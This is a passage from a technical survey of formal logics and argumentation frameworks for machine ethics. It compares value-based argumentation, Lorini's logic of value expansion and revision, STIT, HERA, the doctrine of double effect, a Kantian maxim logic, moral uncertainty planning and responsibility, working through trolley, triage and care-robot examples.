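A designer can compare the reasons for and against plans instead of scoring whole plans. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, holds that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. Each argument has a value, and each audience has its own ranking of values. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, state the basic rule that an attack succeeds only if the audience does not prefer the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. Two audiences can therefore agree on all the facts and arguments and still accept different conclusions.

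In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) apply this to plans. They first use a modal logic of actions to check which sequences of actions achieve the agent's goal, and which values each step promotes or demotes. They then construct supporting arguments, which recommend a plan because it promotes some value, and blocking arguments, which oppose a plan because it demotes one. Supporting arguments for different plans attack each other, as do supporting and blocking arguments about the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument's value is less important than the target's.

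In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine. Its values, in order of importance, are safety, its own good condition and privacy.

| Route | Supporting arguments | Blocking arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Through a neighbour's garden | None | It invades the neighbour's privacy |
| Along the normal path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | It respects privacy | It is unsafe |
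| Along the normal path, over the crosswalk, then through water | It respects privacy; it is safe | The robot gets wet |

The robot accepts a set of arguments if none of them defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats a member. The argument that the third route is safe promotes the most important value, and nothing defeats it. It defeats the objection about getting wet, which would otherwise defeat the argument that the route respects privacy. The objection that the second route is unsafe rules it out, and no argument supports the first. The robot therefore takes the third route.

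Luo and colleagues prefer this method because it avoids lifting an order of values to an order of plans, and they think there is no ultimately correct way to do that. But their method can count a plan as optimal when another plan satisfies all the same values and one more, which comparison by inclusion would rule out. Suppose the care robot's three plans each have one supporting argument for every value they satisfy. If safety comes first, P wins, as it should. If privacy comes first, Q and R both defeat P. They also defeat each other, because each has an argument based on privacy, and Q's further argument from punctuality is too weak to affect R's. This leaves two largest acceptable sets of arguments, one supporting Q and one supporting R. Luo and colleagues count a plan as optimal if at least one such set supports it, so R is optimal even though Q satisfies every value that R does, and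 punctuality too.

Adding a blocking argument that R makes the robot late would not help, because the argument from privacy defeats it. A designer could instead discard every plan that ranks below another by inclusion, then use the arguments to choose among the rest.

#### One strong reason or many weak ones

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) refuse on principle to add up reasons. They follow T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections must come from individuals, and no number of weaker objections adds up to a stronger one.

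In one example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The smoker's privacy objection has a strength of 3, and the partner's claim to make informed choices has a strength of 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. It would do the same if ten other people each had a claim of strength 2.

This fits cases where many trivial interests oppose one serious interest, but it gives no guidance in the trolley problem. If the five people on the main track and the one on the side track each have an equally strong claim to live, the arguments on both sides defeat each other. The people concerned also supply the strengths of their own claims, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues warn that people could exaggerate to get their way.

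#### Arguments from norms

In other systems, arguments start from norms. In *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Strasser, 2022), an argument can conclude that a norm does not apply in the circumstances, so reasoning can remove a norm instead of outweighing it. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) introduces a calculus that represents several types of normative conflict as attacks between arguments, including dilemmas and conflicts between general and specific norms.

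van Berkel (2026), in *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, brings values into this approach. The two kinds of consideration can be connected by asking which value each norm serves and using the order of values to decide which norm prevails. Bench-Capon has used an order of values in this way to decide when an agent should violate a norm, with an example from road traffic. But *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* notes that a norm may fail to promote the value it exists to promote. The connection then has to be checked case by case, since following a privacy rule does not always protect anyone's privacy.

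### Can incommensurable values be weighed at all?

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A critic may say that no number of on-time arrivals equals a patient's privacy in value, so weights such as 5, 3 and 1 do not measure anything.

This is a serious objection to choosing a single weighting, but not to the inclusion criterion. Q is better than R because it satisfies the same value as R and one more, whether or not privacy and punctuality share a unit. The agreement result uses weightings only as a test, and their agreement shows that the verdict does not depend on any exchange rate between values. Priorities do not require a common unit either, since one can hold that safety comes before punctuality without being able to say how many minutes a patient's safety is worth.

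A designer who thinks that correct weights exist, but does not know them, might average the scores from several possible sets of weights. This requires a common scale between the sets, so the problem of incommensurability returns. Suppose the weights 5, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 2 seem equally likely to be right. P scores 5 under the first set and 3 under the second, while Q scores 4 under both, so they tie with an average of 4. Doubling the first set to 10, 6, 2 leaves every ranking based on that set unchanged, but P now averages 6.5 and Q averages 6. If the second set is doubled instead, Q averages 6 and P averages 5.5. Q ranks above R in all of these cases.

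Numerical weights do not have to produce a complete ranking of options. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai et al., 2026) formalises philosopher Chris Tucker's theory that reasons have two kinds of weight: *justifying* weight, which helps to make an option permissible, and *requiring* weight, which helps to make its alternatives impermissible. In a comparison between two options, one is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight. An option is permissible overall if it passes this test against every alternative.

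In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and be badly burned, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch.

| Comparison | First option: justifying against opposing requiring weight | Second option: justifying against opposing requiring weight | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the child or watch | 100 against 0 | 500 against 100 | Both |
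| Go to the café or save the child | 525 against 100 | 100 against 25 | Both |
| Go to the café or watch | 25 against 0 | 0 against 25 | Only the café |

Suppose a child is trapped in a burning building and you have promised to go to a café. Avoiding burns justifies staying out of the building, but does not require it. You may therefore save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand and watch, because that would break your promise and protect you from burns no better than going to the café would.

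Giving each option a single score could not produce this pattern. If two options were both permissible only when their scores were equal, saving the child would tie with both watching and going to the café, so those two would also tie with each other. If the promise becomes slightly more important, with its weight rising from 25 to 30, going to the café and saving the child both remain permissible. Incomparable outcomes behave the same way when one improves slightly, so a designer can use numbers without assuming that every conflict of values has a winner or an exact tie.

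## How do preferences change when values change?

An agent that computes its ranking from its values has to recompute the ranking when it acquires a new value. Lorini calls the addition of a value *value expansion* and adds an operator for it. The formula [+J ψ]φ means that φ is true after every agent in the group J has added ψ to its values. The change is public, so all the agents know about it, know that the others know, and so on. For a single agent, we can write [+ψ]φ.

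The worlds and the information sets stay the same. For each agent in J, three things change:

- Its list of values gains the set of worlds in its information set where ψ is true.
- Its order loses every ranking w ⪯ v in which ψ is true at w and false at v.
- An ideal world stays ideal only if ψ is true there.

Suppose a hospital unit has two ventilators, and its triage program is responsible only for patient A. Its only value is saving A. The unit then admits patient B, and the program adds q, "the program saves B".

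| World | The program saves | Values satisfied before | Values satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | Neither | None | None |
| w1 | A only | Saving A (ideal) | Saving A |
| w2 | B only | None | Saving B |
| w3 | Both | Saving A (ideal) | Saving A, saving B (ideal) |

The expansion deletes three rankings:

- w3 ⪯ w1. Saving both used to tie with saving A only, and is now strictly better.
- w2 ⪯ w0. Saving B only used to tie with saving neither, and is now strictly better.
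- w2 ⪯ w1. Saving A only used to be strictly better than saving B only, and the two are now incomparable.

The inclusion criterion gives the same order for the longer list. World v satisfies every value on the longer list that w satisfies exactly when v satisfies every value on the old list that w satisfies and, if ψ is true at w, it is also true at v.

Lorini's verbal explanation reverses the direction. It describes the step as removing "all preferences of a ψ-world over a ¬ψ-world", but the formula removes rankings that put a ¬ψ-world at least as high as a ψ-world. If we followed the verbal explanation, we would delete w1 ⪯ w3 and keep w3 ⪯ w1. A program that had just started to value saving B would then rank saving A alone strictly above saving both. The formula is correct, and the axioms below are consistent with it.

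Expansion only deletes rankings, so it can turn a tie into a strict preference, or a strict preference into incomparability, but it cannot reverse a strict preference. So an agent that comes to prefer an outcome it used to rank strictly lower must have lost a value.

### Reasoning about a change before it happens

Lorini's reduction axioms restate what will be true after an expansion in terms of what is true now. The two most important ones, for an agent that adopts the new value, are:

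- [+ψ]Vφ ↔ (V[+ψ]φ ∨ K(ψ ↔ [+ψ]φ))
- [+ψ][⪯]φ ↔ ((ψ → [⪯](ψ → [+ψ]φ)) ∧ (¬ψ → [⪯][+ψ]φ))

Under the first axiom, the agent will value φ if the set of worlds where φ will be true is already on its list or is the set it is about to add. The second axiom has two cases. At a ψ-world, only ψ-worlds will remain at least as good as the current world, so φ only has to become true at the ψ-worlds that are at least as good now. At a ¬ψ-world, the expansion deletes nothing, so φ has to become true at every world that is now at least as good.

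The other axioms are simpler. Basic sentences keep their truth values, [+ψ] passes through "not", "and" and K, and [+ψ]id is equivalent to id ∧ ψ.

We can use them to work out when [+q][⪯]q is true, meaning that after the program comes to value saving B, every outcome at least as good as the present one saves B:

1. The axiom for [⪯] gives (q → [⪯](q → [+q]q)) ∧ (¬q → [⪯][+q]q).
2. Expansion does not change whether B lives, so we can replace [+q]q with q. This gives (q → [⪯](q → q)) ∧ (¬q → [⪯]q).
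3. The first half is a theorem. In the second half, [⪯]q implies q and so cannot be true together with ¬q. The second half is therefore equivalent to q.

So the formula is true exactly where the program saves B, which matches the table.

The same procedure removes the dynamic operators from any formula, starting with the innermost, so completeness carries over from the static logic to the dynamic one. Suppose φ is a valid formula that contains dynamic operators. The reduction axioms prove that φ is equivalent to some formula φ′ without dynamic operators, so φ′ is also valid. The static logic is complete, so it proves φ′, and φ follows.

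This also means the new operator adds no expressive power. An auditor cannot uncover an agent's hidden values by asking how it would rank outcomes after adopting a new value, because every such question is equivalent to one about the agent as it is now.

Adding ψ to an agent's values does not always make the agent value ψ. It does if ψ concerns only facts, such as who lives. But suppose a program does not yet value saving A, and ψ is "the program saves A and does not value saving A". Then ψ is true in exactly the worlds where the program saves A, so the program adds that set of worlds to its values. It now values saving A. This makes ψ false in every world, so the program has not come to value ψ.

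### Beside the other values or above them

Van Benthem and Liu had already studied the same change to an order in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (2007), where they called it "suggestion". In their example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" Accepting the suggestion deletes the ranking of staying at home as at least as good as the trip, so the person now prefers the trip. If the two options had been incomparable, the suggestion would have had no effect, because there would have been no ranking to delete.

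Van Benthem and Liu start from a preference ranking that isn't derived from values, and change it directly. They prove that a suggestion keeps the ranking reflexive and transitive but may leave some worlds incomparable. For example, suggesting both that a person take the trip and that they stay at home removes every ranking between the two options. In Lorini's logic, the same two suggestions would leave the person valuing both options and having no ideal world.

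A command is stronger. In a *radical upgrade* with ψ, every ψ-world becomes strictly better than every ¬ψ-world, and the old order remains within each group. *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, also by van Benthem and Liu, connects both operations to priority graphs. Adding a property beside the existing ones, with no order of importance between them, changes the ranking of worlds as a suggestion does. Adding it above all the others produces a radical upgrade. A designer can also add it below the others, where it only breaks ties. For the triage program, the three methods give different results:

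| Position of "saving B" | Ranking of the outcomes |
|---|---|
| Beside "saving A" | Both first, neither last; A only and B only are incomparable |
| Above "saving A" | Both, B only, A only, neither |
| Below "saving A" | Both, A only, B only, neither |

Radical upgrade reverses a strict preference, since the program used to rank saving only A above saving only B. Lorini's agent could not make this change and still value saving A, because under the inclusion criterion an outcome is at least as good as another only if it satisfies every value the other satisfies. The agent would have to replace "saving A" with "saving both" and "saving at least one", alongside "saving B". These three values produce the ranking in the second row.

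Repeated radical upgrades also make the latest instruction the most important. Van Benthem and Liu consider this too strong in many cases. In a triage program it would be dangerous, because whoever entered the last instruction would overrule everyone else. Adding a new value alongside the existing ones does not automatically give it priority over them.

### Keeping values achievable and consistent

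A value expansion may not preserve value realism or value consistency. Lorini leaves the details for later work but gives a condition for preserving each. To preserve realism, an agent should add ψ only if K̂ψ is true, so that the new value is achievable. To preserve consistency, it should add ψ only if K̂(ψ ∧ id) is true, so that some ideal world also satisfies the new value.

In the original ventilator case, the second requirement has the unwelcome effect of making the program's values depend on which patient arrives first. Suppose the unit has one ventilator, and the program already values saving A when B arrives. It could save B, so a realistic program can adopt that value. But in its only ideal world it saves A and B dies, so a program that has to stay consistent cannot also value saving B.

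Expansion can also violate realism even if the new value is compatible with what the agent actually knows, because it applies throughout the model, including to information sets that someone else only thinks the agent might have. Suppose a doctor thinks that B can still be saved, while a nurse suspects that the doctor knows B cannot be saved. If the doctor publicly adopts the value of saving B, the information set that the nurse thinks the doctor might have gains an empty value, and the model no longer satisfies realism.

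### Forgetting a value

Lorini also leaves *value forgetting*, which removes a value from the list, for future work. The old order and the forgotten value are not enough to determine the new order, so forgetting is not simply expansion in reverse. Suppose two programs each have two ventilators. The first values saving A and saving B, and the second has saving both as a third value. They rank the four outcomes the same way. If both forget saving B, the first becomes indifferent between saving A only and saving both, but the second still prefers saving both.

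No reduction axiom for forgetting is possible in Lorini's static language, as an example with two programs shows. Both programs use a language that can express "A lives" with a sentence p but cannot express which of two identical machines the unit is running. In the first program's model, the only outcomes are that A lives and that A dies. The second program's model has four outcomes, because A can live or die with either machine 1 or machine 2 running.

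1. The first program's only value is that A lives. The second has this value and two more: that A lives or machine 1 is running, and that A lives or machine 2 is running.
2. In both models, the worlds where A lives are ideal and strictly better than the rest, and Vφ is true only when φ is equivalent to p. Every static formula is therefore true in the same cases in both, depending only on whether A lives.
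3. Both programs now forget that A lives. The first has no values left and becomes indifferent.
4. The second still ranks A's survival higher, because it satisfies both remaining values, while A's death satisfies only one of them.
5. At a world where A lives, [⪯]p is now false for the first program and true for the second. No static formula could have predicted this difference, since all of them agreed beforehand.

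A complete logic of forgetting would therefore need a richer static language or a different kind of proof.

Priority graphs have a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fenrong Liu proved that deleting priorities has no definable counterpart at the level of worlds. "Definable" means expressible in propositional dynamic logic, which builds new relations from old ones by testing formulas, following one relation after another and choosing between relations. Suggestion and radical upgrade are definable.

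Van Benthem and Liu explain that different priority graphs can produce the same order but stop doing so when their top elements are deleted. For example, the lists "saving A, saving B" and "saving both, saving A, saving B" rank the four outcomes in the same way. Deleting the first item leaves "saving B" in one case and "saving A, saving B" in the other, so the original order alone does not determine the new one. Conversely, some definable changes to an order do not keep it reflexive, so no change to a priority graph can reproduce them.

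An agent can easily delete a value if it stores its values as formulas, because it can erase the formula and recompute the ranking. Storing values as sets of worlds is less suitable because different values can be the same set. In the trolley case, the values of saving each of the five people are all the same set, so an agent that forgot one would forget the other four as well.

### Restoring consistency

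In Lorini's planned *value revision*, an agent first adds the new value and then restores consistency. Suppose a program with one ventilator values saving patient A and then adds the value of saving patient B. It must drop one of the two values. Dropping the second amounts to rejecting the new value, while a rule of dropping the first would mean that a new value always replaces an older one it conflicts with. If any two of three values are compatible but all three together are not, dropping any one restores consistency. The values alone do not determine which one to drop, though a priority order could.

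The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar ambiguity that Sven Ove Hansson found in preference revision. To accept that φ is at least as good as ψ, an agent can move φ up or ψ down. Hansson rejects using priorities to choose between these changes and proposes a similarity measure that keeps the new preferences as close as possible to the old ones.

Revision also discards values that the agent may need again. Suppose the program drops the value of saving B, and a porter then brings a second ventilator. The program values only saving A, so it is indifferent between saving both patients and saving only A. A program that had kept both values would save both patients. It therefore seems better to set a value aside for a single decision, as Grandi and colleagues' planning agent does, than to delete it.

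### New values or new information?

Preferences can also change while values stay the same. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give the example of someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. Throughout, this person ranks eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating old sushi. The news changes which outcomes are plausible. The most plausible outcome of eating the sushi was eating fresh fish, which is better than not eating, but is now eating old fish, which is worse.

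This suggests a test in which the agent ranks fully described outcomes before and after the change. If the ranking is the same, new information explains the change of preference. If the agent now ranks not eating above eating fresh sushi, its values or tastes have changed, as when someone grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard (another of Lang and van der Torre's examples).

Lang and van der Torre point out that the result depends on what the language can express. If the language has a sentence for eating but none for freshness, the only outcomes are eating and not eating, and their ranking does change. *Preference Change and Information Processing* (Liu 2006) does not separate the two kinds of change. In its system, news adds or subtracts points. A planned park raises the score of a nearby flat by one, and a rising crime rate lowers it again. This makes it easy to track which flat is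 ahead, but the final scores do not show whether the buyer has learned something or has come to care about different things.

An agent's preferences can change even when it learns something it already expected. Lang and van der Torre show this with an abstract example that we can read as a choice between two restaurants. A diner expects to go to the expensive one and eat well there, but expects bad food at the cheap one, and so prefers the expensive one. The diner then learns that the food will be good, as they expected. Since this now holds even if they go to the cheap restaurant, and they would rather eat well cheaply, their preference reverses. The news fits the diner's overall expectations but is surprising on the assumption that they go to the cheap restaurant. Under modest conditions on how beliefs change, news that the agent expects under *each* option leaves the preference unchanged.

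New information can also lead to regret, which van Benthem and Liu express as knowing that φ is false while φ is true in some world that is at least as good. The ranking must then include worlds the agent has ruled out, so they define a form of learning that keeps these worlds in the model and cuts only the knowledge links to them. Someone who accepts a suggestion to take a trip and then learns that the trip is impossible can still regret not being able to go. Lorini's agent cannot have this kind of regret because it ranks only outcomes it considers possible.

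Lorini's logic reproduces the change of mind about the sushi. If the agent has two values, eating fresh sushi and not eating old sushi, the inclusion criterion yields the ranking in the example. While the agent does not know whether the fish is fresh, the best outcome it considers possible is eating fresh sushi, so eating is its only rational choice. Once it knows that the fish is old, its only rational choice is not to eat. But eating would still be the only rational choice if the agent thought that the fish was almost certainly old. The logic distinguishes only between what the agent knows and what it cannot rule out, so a remote chance of fresh fish counts as much as a near certainty.

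## How can actions, intentions, duties and uncertainty be represented?

Lorini's operator C, "can rationally choose", applies to states of affairs, not actions. By the theorem (Vφ ∧ K̂φ) → Cφ, a farm robot that values rain and considers it possible can rationally choose rain. The Logic of Evaluation has no operator for action, cause, intention, duty or probability, and each needs a different formalism.

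The trolley case is a useful test of these logics. A control system can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. If the system values all six lives, the two outcomes are incomparable and either choice is rational. If there is also a remote chance that the trolley will derail harmlessly when left alone, that outcome is the only best alternative, because all six people live and every value is satisfied. The system's only rational choice is then to leave the trolley alone, however unlikely the derailment. This is bad advice because the system cannot make the trolley derail and it almost certainly won't derail by itself.

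### Seeing to it that

STIT logic, named after "seeing to it that", represents what an agent can bring about. Many futures are possible at the moment of choice, and the agent's options divide them into groups. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future in the group it picks and φ was not inevitable. The farm robot cannot see to it that it rains, because each of its options leaves both wet and dry futures open.

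In the trolley case without the derailment, a system that diverts the trolley sees to it that the five live and that the one dies. If the system does nothing, it sees to it that the five die, because they die in every future compatible with doing nothing and could have lived. STIT therefore treats this omission like any other choice, but does not determine which option is right.

*Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) classifies STIT among the theories that identify an action with its result. Dynamic logic also represents the means, so it can distinguish pulling a switch from pushing someone onto the track even if the same people live and die. A modeller can use both approaches, since *A dynamic logic of agency I* (Herzig and Lorini) reconstructs STIT from operators for actions and historical necessity.

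Adding the condition that the agent can see to it that φ does not repair C when the derailment is possible. C is true of "the five survive" because of the derailment, and the system can see to it that they survive by diverting. But diverting is the only way it can do so, and C is false of diverting. A proper operator for rational action would have to compare whole options, each with several possible outcomes, which brings back the lifting problem.

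Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, presents two of his earlier logics, from 2012 and 2016. The 2012 logic is a variant of STIT with explicit actions. Unlike the Logic of Evaluation, these logics cover desires as well as moral values. An agent's preferences depend on both, and its moral sensitivity m, a number from 0 to a fixed maximum, sets the balance. At 0 only desires count, and at the maximum only moral values do. Lorini's conditions for the cases in between fit a weighted sum:

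utility = (max − m) × desirability + m × ideality

Suppose the maximum is 10 and the control system desires to keep the trolley undamaged, but diverting would damage it. Diverting scores 6 for ideality and 1 for desirability, while leaving the trolley alone scores 2 and 9. The utilities are then 10 + 5m and 90 − 7m, so the system diverts if m is 7 or more. The decision depends on the ideality scores, which the modeller has to supply because a list of values does not contain them.

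### Causes, means and intentions

HERA is a software library for robots that judge actions by several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation by its possible actions and consequences, equations for what causes what, a utility for each consequence, and the agent's intentions. Their trolley model has two equations:

- The one dies if and only if the agent throws the switch.
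- The five die if and only if the agent does not throw the switch.

The death of the one person has a utility of −1, and their survival has a utility of +1. The deaths of the five have a utility of −5, and their survival has a utility of +5. The agent that throws the switch intends to prevent the five deaths.

| Principle | An option is permissible if | Throw the switch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
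| Utilitarian | No other option has a higher total utility | Permitted (total 4) | Forbidden (total −4) |
| Pareto | No other option is better in some respect and worse in none | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Any harm is an unintended and proportionate side effect | Permitted | Not applicable |

The Pareto principle works like the inclusion criterion and gives the same answer. Applying the doctrine of double effect requires the causal equations. The doctrine allows an action with a bad effect only if the action is not bad in itself, the agent intends a good effect and no bad one, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. In HERA, y is a cause of φ if both are true and φ would have been false if y had been false. The death on the side track does not cause the rescue, since the five would still be safe if the diverted trolley missed the one person.

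Lindner and colleagues are less clear about refraining. They mark it "not applicable" in their table because it has no direct consequences, but call it permissible in the text. Read literally, their formula makes refraining impermissible, because it requires an intended good consequence. Refraining has no consequences only because it is a separate variable that appears in neither equation. By the same definition of cause, *not throwing the switch* does cause the five deaths, which agrees with STIT.

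*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Proof rules, rather than possible worlds, give these operators their meaning. The paper tests the logic on two scenarios in which a trolley threatens two people. The agent can switch the trolley towards a third person in one scenario, and push the third person in front of it in the other. Each death counts as −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. The program permits switching but not pushing, because the scenarios differ only in whether the harm is a means of saving the two people.

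To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the third person, switching still saves the two, but in the pushing case there is nobody to push and the trolley hits the two. This test removes the whole person, while HERA's test considers only the death. If a HERA modeller writes that the five survive because the man's body stops the trolley, his death does not cause their survival, and pushing him is permissible. To forbid pushing, the modeller has to treat being hit as bad in itself or write the equations so that the death saves the five.

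Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also assume that the agent is obligated to save the two, and derive its intention to save them from that obligation. The agent has no such obligation to the third person. If it did, the same rule would also make it intend to save that person, and it could not carry out both intentions. They leave the further condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all for later work.

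They argue that utilities cannot replace intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect. The Logic of Evaluation could not express this difference, since it does not even distinguish valuing the rescue from valuing the death that always comes with it. An agent can also intend something and fail to do it, for example if the switch jams. *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) therefore treats the attempt as a separate step between intention and action.

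### Duties that depend on the purpose

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) evaluates an agent's purpose together with its action. His logic, FULL, formalises Kant's formula of the universal law, which requires agents to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim has the form For(φ, ψ), read as "I will do φ in order to achieve ψ". The terms "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to maxims instead of actions.

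Karli, for example, considers making Jan a false promise of repayment to get money for travel. The test has three steps:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Given the background facts that someone else wants such money and that nobody believes promises where people make false ones, her own promise will not get her the money.
2. She also wills to act on her maxim, and therefore wills that her promise *does* get her the money.
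3. These contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because cutting would still save patients if every surgeon did it. Someone who makes the same cut to murder a rival for a job fails the test.

We can apply the test to the trolley problem, assuming only the causal facts as background. If everyone diverted trolleys to save people, diverting would still save them, so diverting to save the five is permissible. Pushing a man in front of the trolley to save the five is also permissible, since his body would still stop it, and so is leaving the trolley alone to spare the one. FULL does not reproduce the distinction between means and side effects. One of its rules is that whoever wills something wills everything it entails, so an agent that wills the rescue also wills the death.

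Olson defines φ as obligatory for purpose ψ if omitting φ for purpose ψ is impermissible. For example, the maxim "I will not divert the trolley, in order to save the five" is impermissible, because an agent that acts on a maxim must will that the action achieves the purpose, and the background facts rule this out. Diverting the trolley to save the five is therefore obligatory. By the same argument, not diverting it in order to spare the one is also obligatory. FULL can express this dilemma without a contradiction because the two duties have different purposes.

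The same reasoning makes every indispensable means obligatory, whatever the purpose. Suppose Karli can get a job only by murdering the other candidate. Olson proves that murder for this purpose is impermissible. But refraining from murder would not get Karli the job, so his definition also makes the murder obligatory. The definition does not distinguish maxims that are wrong from maxims that are ineffective.

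### Probability and moral uncertainty

Planning under uncertainty requires probabilities. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, combine them with several moral theories at once. They use Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which an agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. Each outcome provides an argument for the plan that led to it. An argument from another plan's outcome defeats this one if two conditions hold for some moral theory:

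- the other outcome is better according to that theory;
- the other plan was also expected to be better beforehand.

The second condition means that an agent need not regret a reasonable risk that turned out badly. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it ends in an outcome the agent would regret, summed over the theories. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose the trolley has a 10% chance of derailing harmlessly if the system leaves it alone, and each death counts as −1. Diverting has an expected utility of −1, and leaving the trolley alone has an expected utility of −4.5. If the system leaves the trolley alone and the five die, it regrets not having diverted. If it diverts, it has nothing to regret, because leaving the trolley alone had the lower expected utility. Non-acceptability is therefore 0.9 for leaving the trolley alone and 0 for diverting, so the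 system diverts, which corrects the advice to hope for a derailment.

A second theory might absolutely forbid diverting a trolley onto anyone. If one theory has priority, the system follows that one. If they rank equally, diverting scores 1 because it is certain to violate the ban, while leaving the trolley alone still scores 0.9, so the system leaves it alone.

The printed formula for non-acceptability differs slightly from the verbal definition because it counts every attack on an argument. Two outcomes of leaving the trolley alone attack the argument for diverting it, so that argument scores 2 under the formula. Suppose diverting might also damage the signals slightly, moderately or badly, and utility takes this damage into account. Three outcomes of diverting then attack the argument for leaving the trolley alone when the five die, which raises that argument's score to 2.7, and the system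 diverts. The moral verdict should not depend on how finely the modeller describes the signals. Counting each theory's regret once per outcome, as the verbal definition does, avoids this problem.

Kolker and colleagues' own example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour Carla's. If he waits, he has a 16% chance of surviving two hours. If each death is assigned a utility of −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4, and stealing, which might kill Carla, has one of −5. A utilitarian would therefore steal, while someone with an absolute ban on stealing would wait. The method assumes known probabilities and a fixed time limit, and the system's stakeholders must choose which moral theories to use.

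An agent may also be unsure what is good. In a deliberately absurd example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot does not know whether deaths and cakes are good or bad. It starts with equal belief in all four combinations, then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. Its belief that killing three people is permissible falls from 0.5 to 0.2 under the utilitarian principle and from 0.75 to 0.36 under the Pareto principle. The Pareto figures are higher because that principle does not weigh one bad consequence against another, so it permits killing even when deaths and cakes are both bad.

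### Responsibility when others also act

The outcome may also depend on other agents. Grandi and colleagues had already used anticipated responsibility to evaluate an agent's plans, but they considered only single values. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends responsibility to sets of values. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had used some other strategy while everyone else did the same. The agent is *passively responsible* for everything that differs, good or bad.

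If the control system leaves the trolley alone, it is responsible for five deaths and for the one person's survival, which partly compensates for the deaths. Parker and colleagues store values as a list of formulas, so the five lives count separately. If all six lives have equal priority, leaving the trolley alone satisfies one value and violates five, for a balance of −4. Diverting the trolley gives a balance of +4, so a system that minimises its responsibility diverts it.

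What other agents might have done can also provide an excuse. Suppose the side track is empty, and two operators each have a switch. The trolley is diverted if exactly one of them flips, but both do, so it stays on course and the five die. Each operator is passively responsible, since the five would have lived if that operator had not flipped. But each can point out that flipping would have been the better choice if the other had done nothing. Parker and colleagues call this a weak excuse, and it means that neither operator has what they call inexcusable responsibility for the deaths, even though the deaths were avoidable.

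The strategies that minimise passive responsibility are provably exactly those that minimise the worst regret the agent could feel. The strategies that minimise inexcusable responsibility are also provably exactly the non-dominated ones, for which no alternative is at least as good whatever the other agents do and sometimes better. For each of the two operators, flipping and not flipping both minimise both kinds of responsibility. The operators need to talk to each other, but the model excludes communication. It also assumes that all agents share the same values.

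Parker and colleagues considered a stronger excuse, which requires that the agent's choice could have been better by at least as much as it was actually worse. They rejected it because it can lead to cycles, in which the agent should have chosen a second strategy over the first, a third over the second, and the first over the third.

Lorini's 2017 slides define a related numerical measure of guilt. An agent's guilt is its sensitivity to a norm multiplied by the gap between the best outcome it could have achieved, given what the other agents did, and the actual outcome. If the number of survivors measures how good an outcome is, leaving the trolley alone produces guilt and diverting it does not. Lorini instead uses a norm inspired by John Rawls, under which an outcome is only as good as it is for the worst-off person. Someone dies whether or not the trolley is diverted, so under that norm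 neither choice gives the system a reason for guilt.

### Lying and retraction

A control system can also save or kill people by what it tells others. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo's captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. In the paper's version, Pablo first says Madrid, which is false. He then says the cemetery, which he also believes to be false, but Ramon happens to be there and dies.

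The trolley version has a saboteur who asks the control system which track five workers are on. The system believes they are on the main track and says they are on the side track. The lie saves them if they are where the system thinks, but kills them if they have moved. Assuming that the system has to give some answer, the theories yield these verdicts:

| Theory | The lie saves the five | The lie kills the five |
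|---|---|---|
| Deontologism: never lie, and never enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Principialism: be honest, with exceptions | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consequentialism by expected results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consequentialism by actual results | Permitted | Forbidden |

Deontologism also forbids the honest answer because it would enable a killing, but the system could follow both rules by staying silent. Principialism comes from Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that we owe the truth only to those who deserve it. In a second variant of principialism, a lie is excusable if honesty would lead to worse consequences. The two variants give different results if the person asking is a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill. HERA's version of the doctrine of double effect would forbid the lie to the saboteur if false beliefs count as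 bad, because the false belief is the means of rescue.

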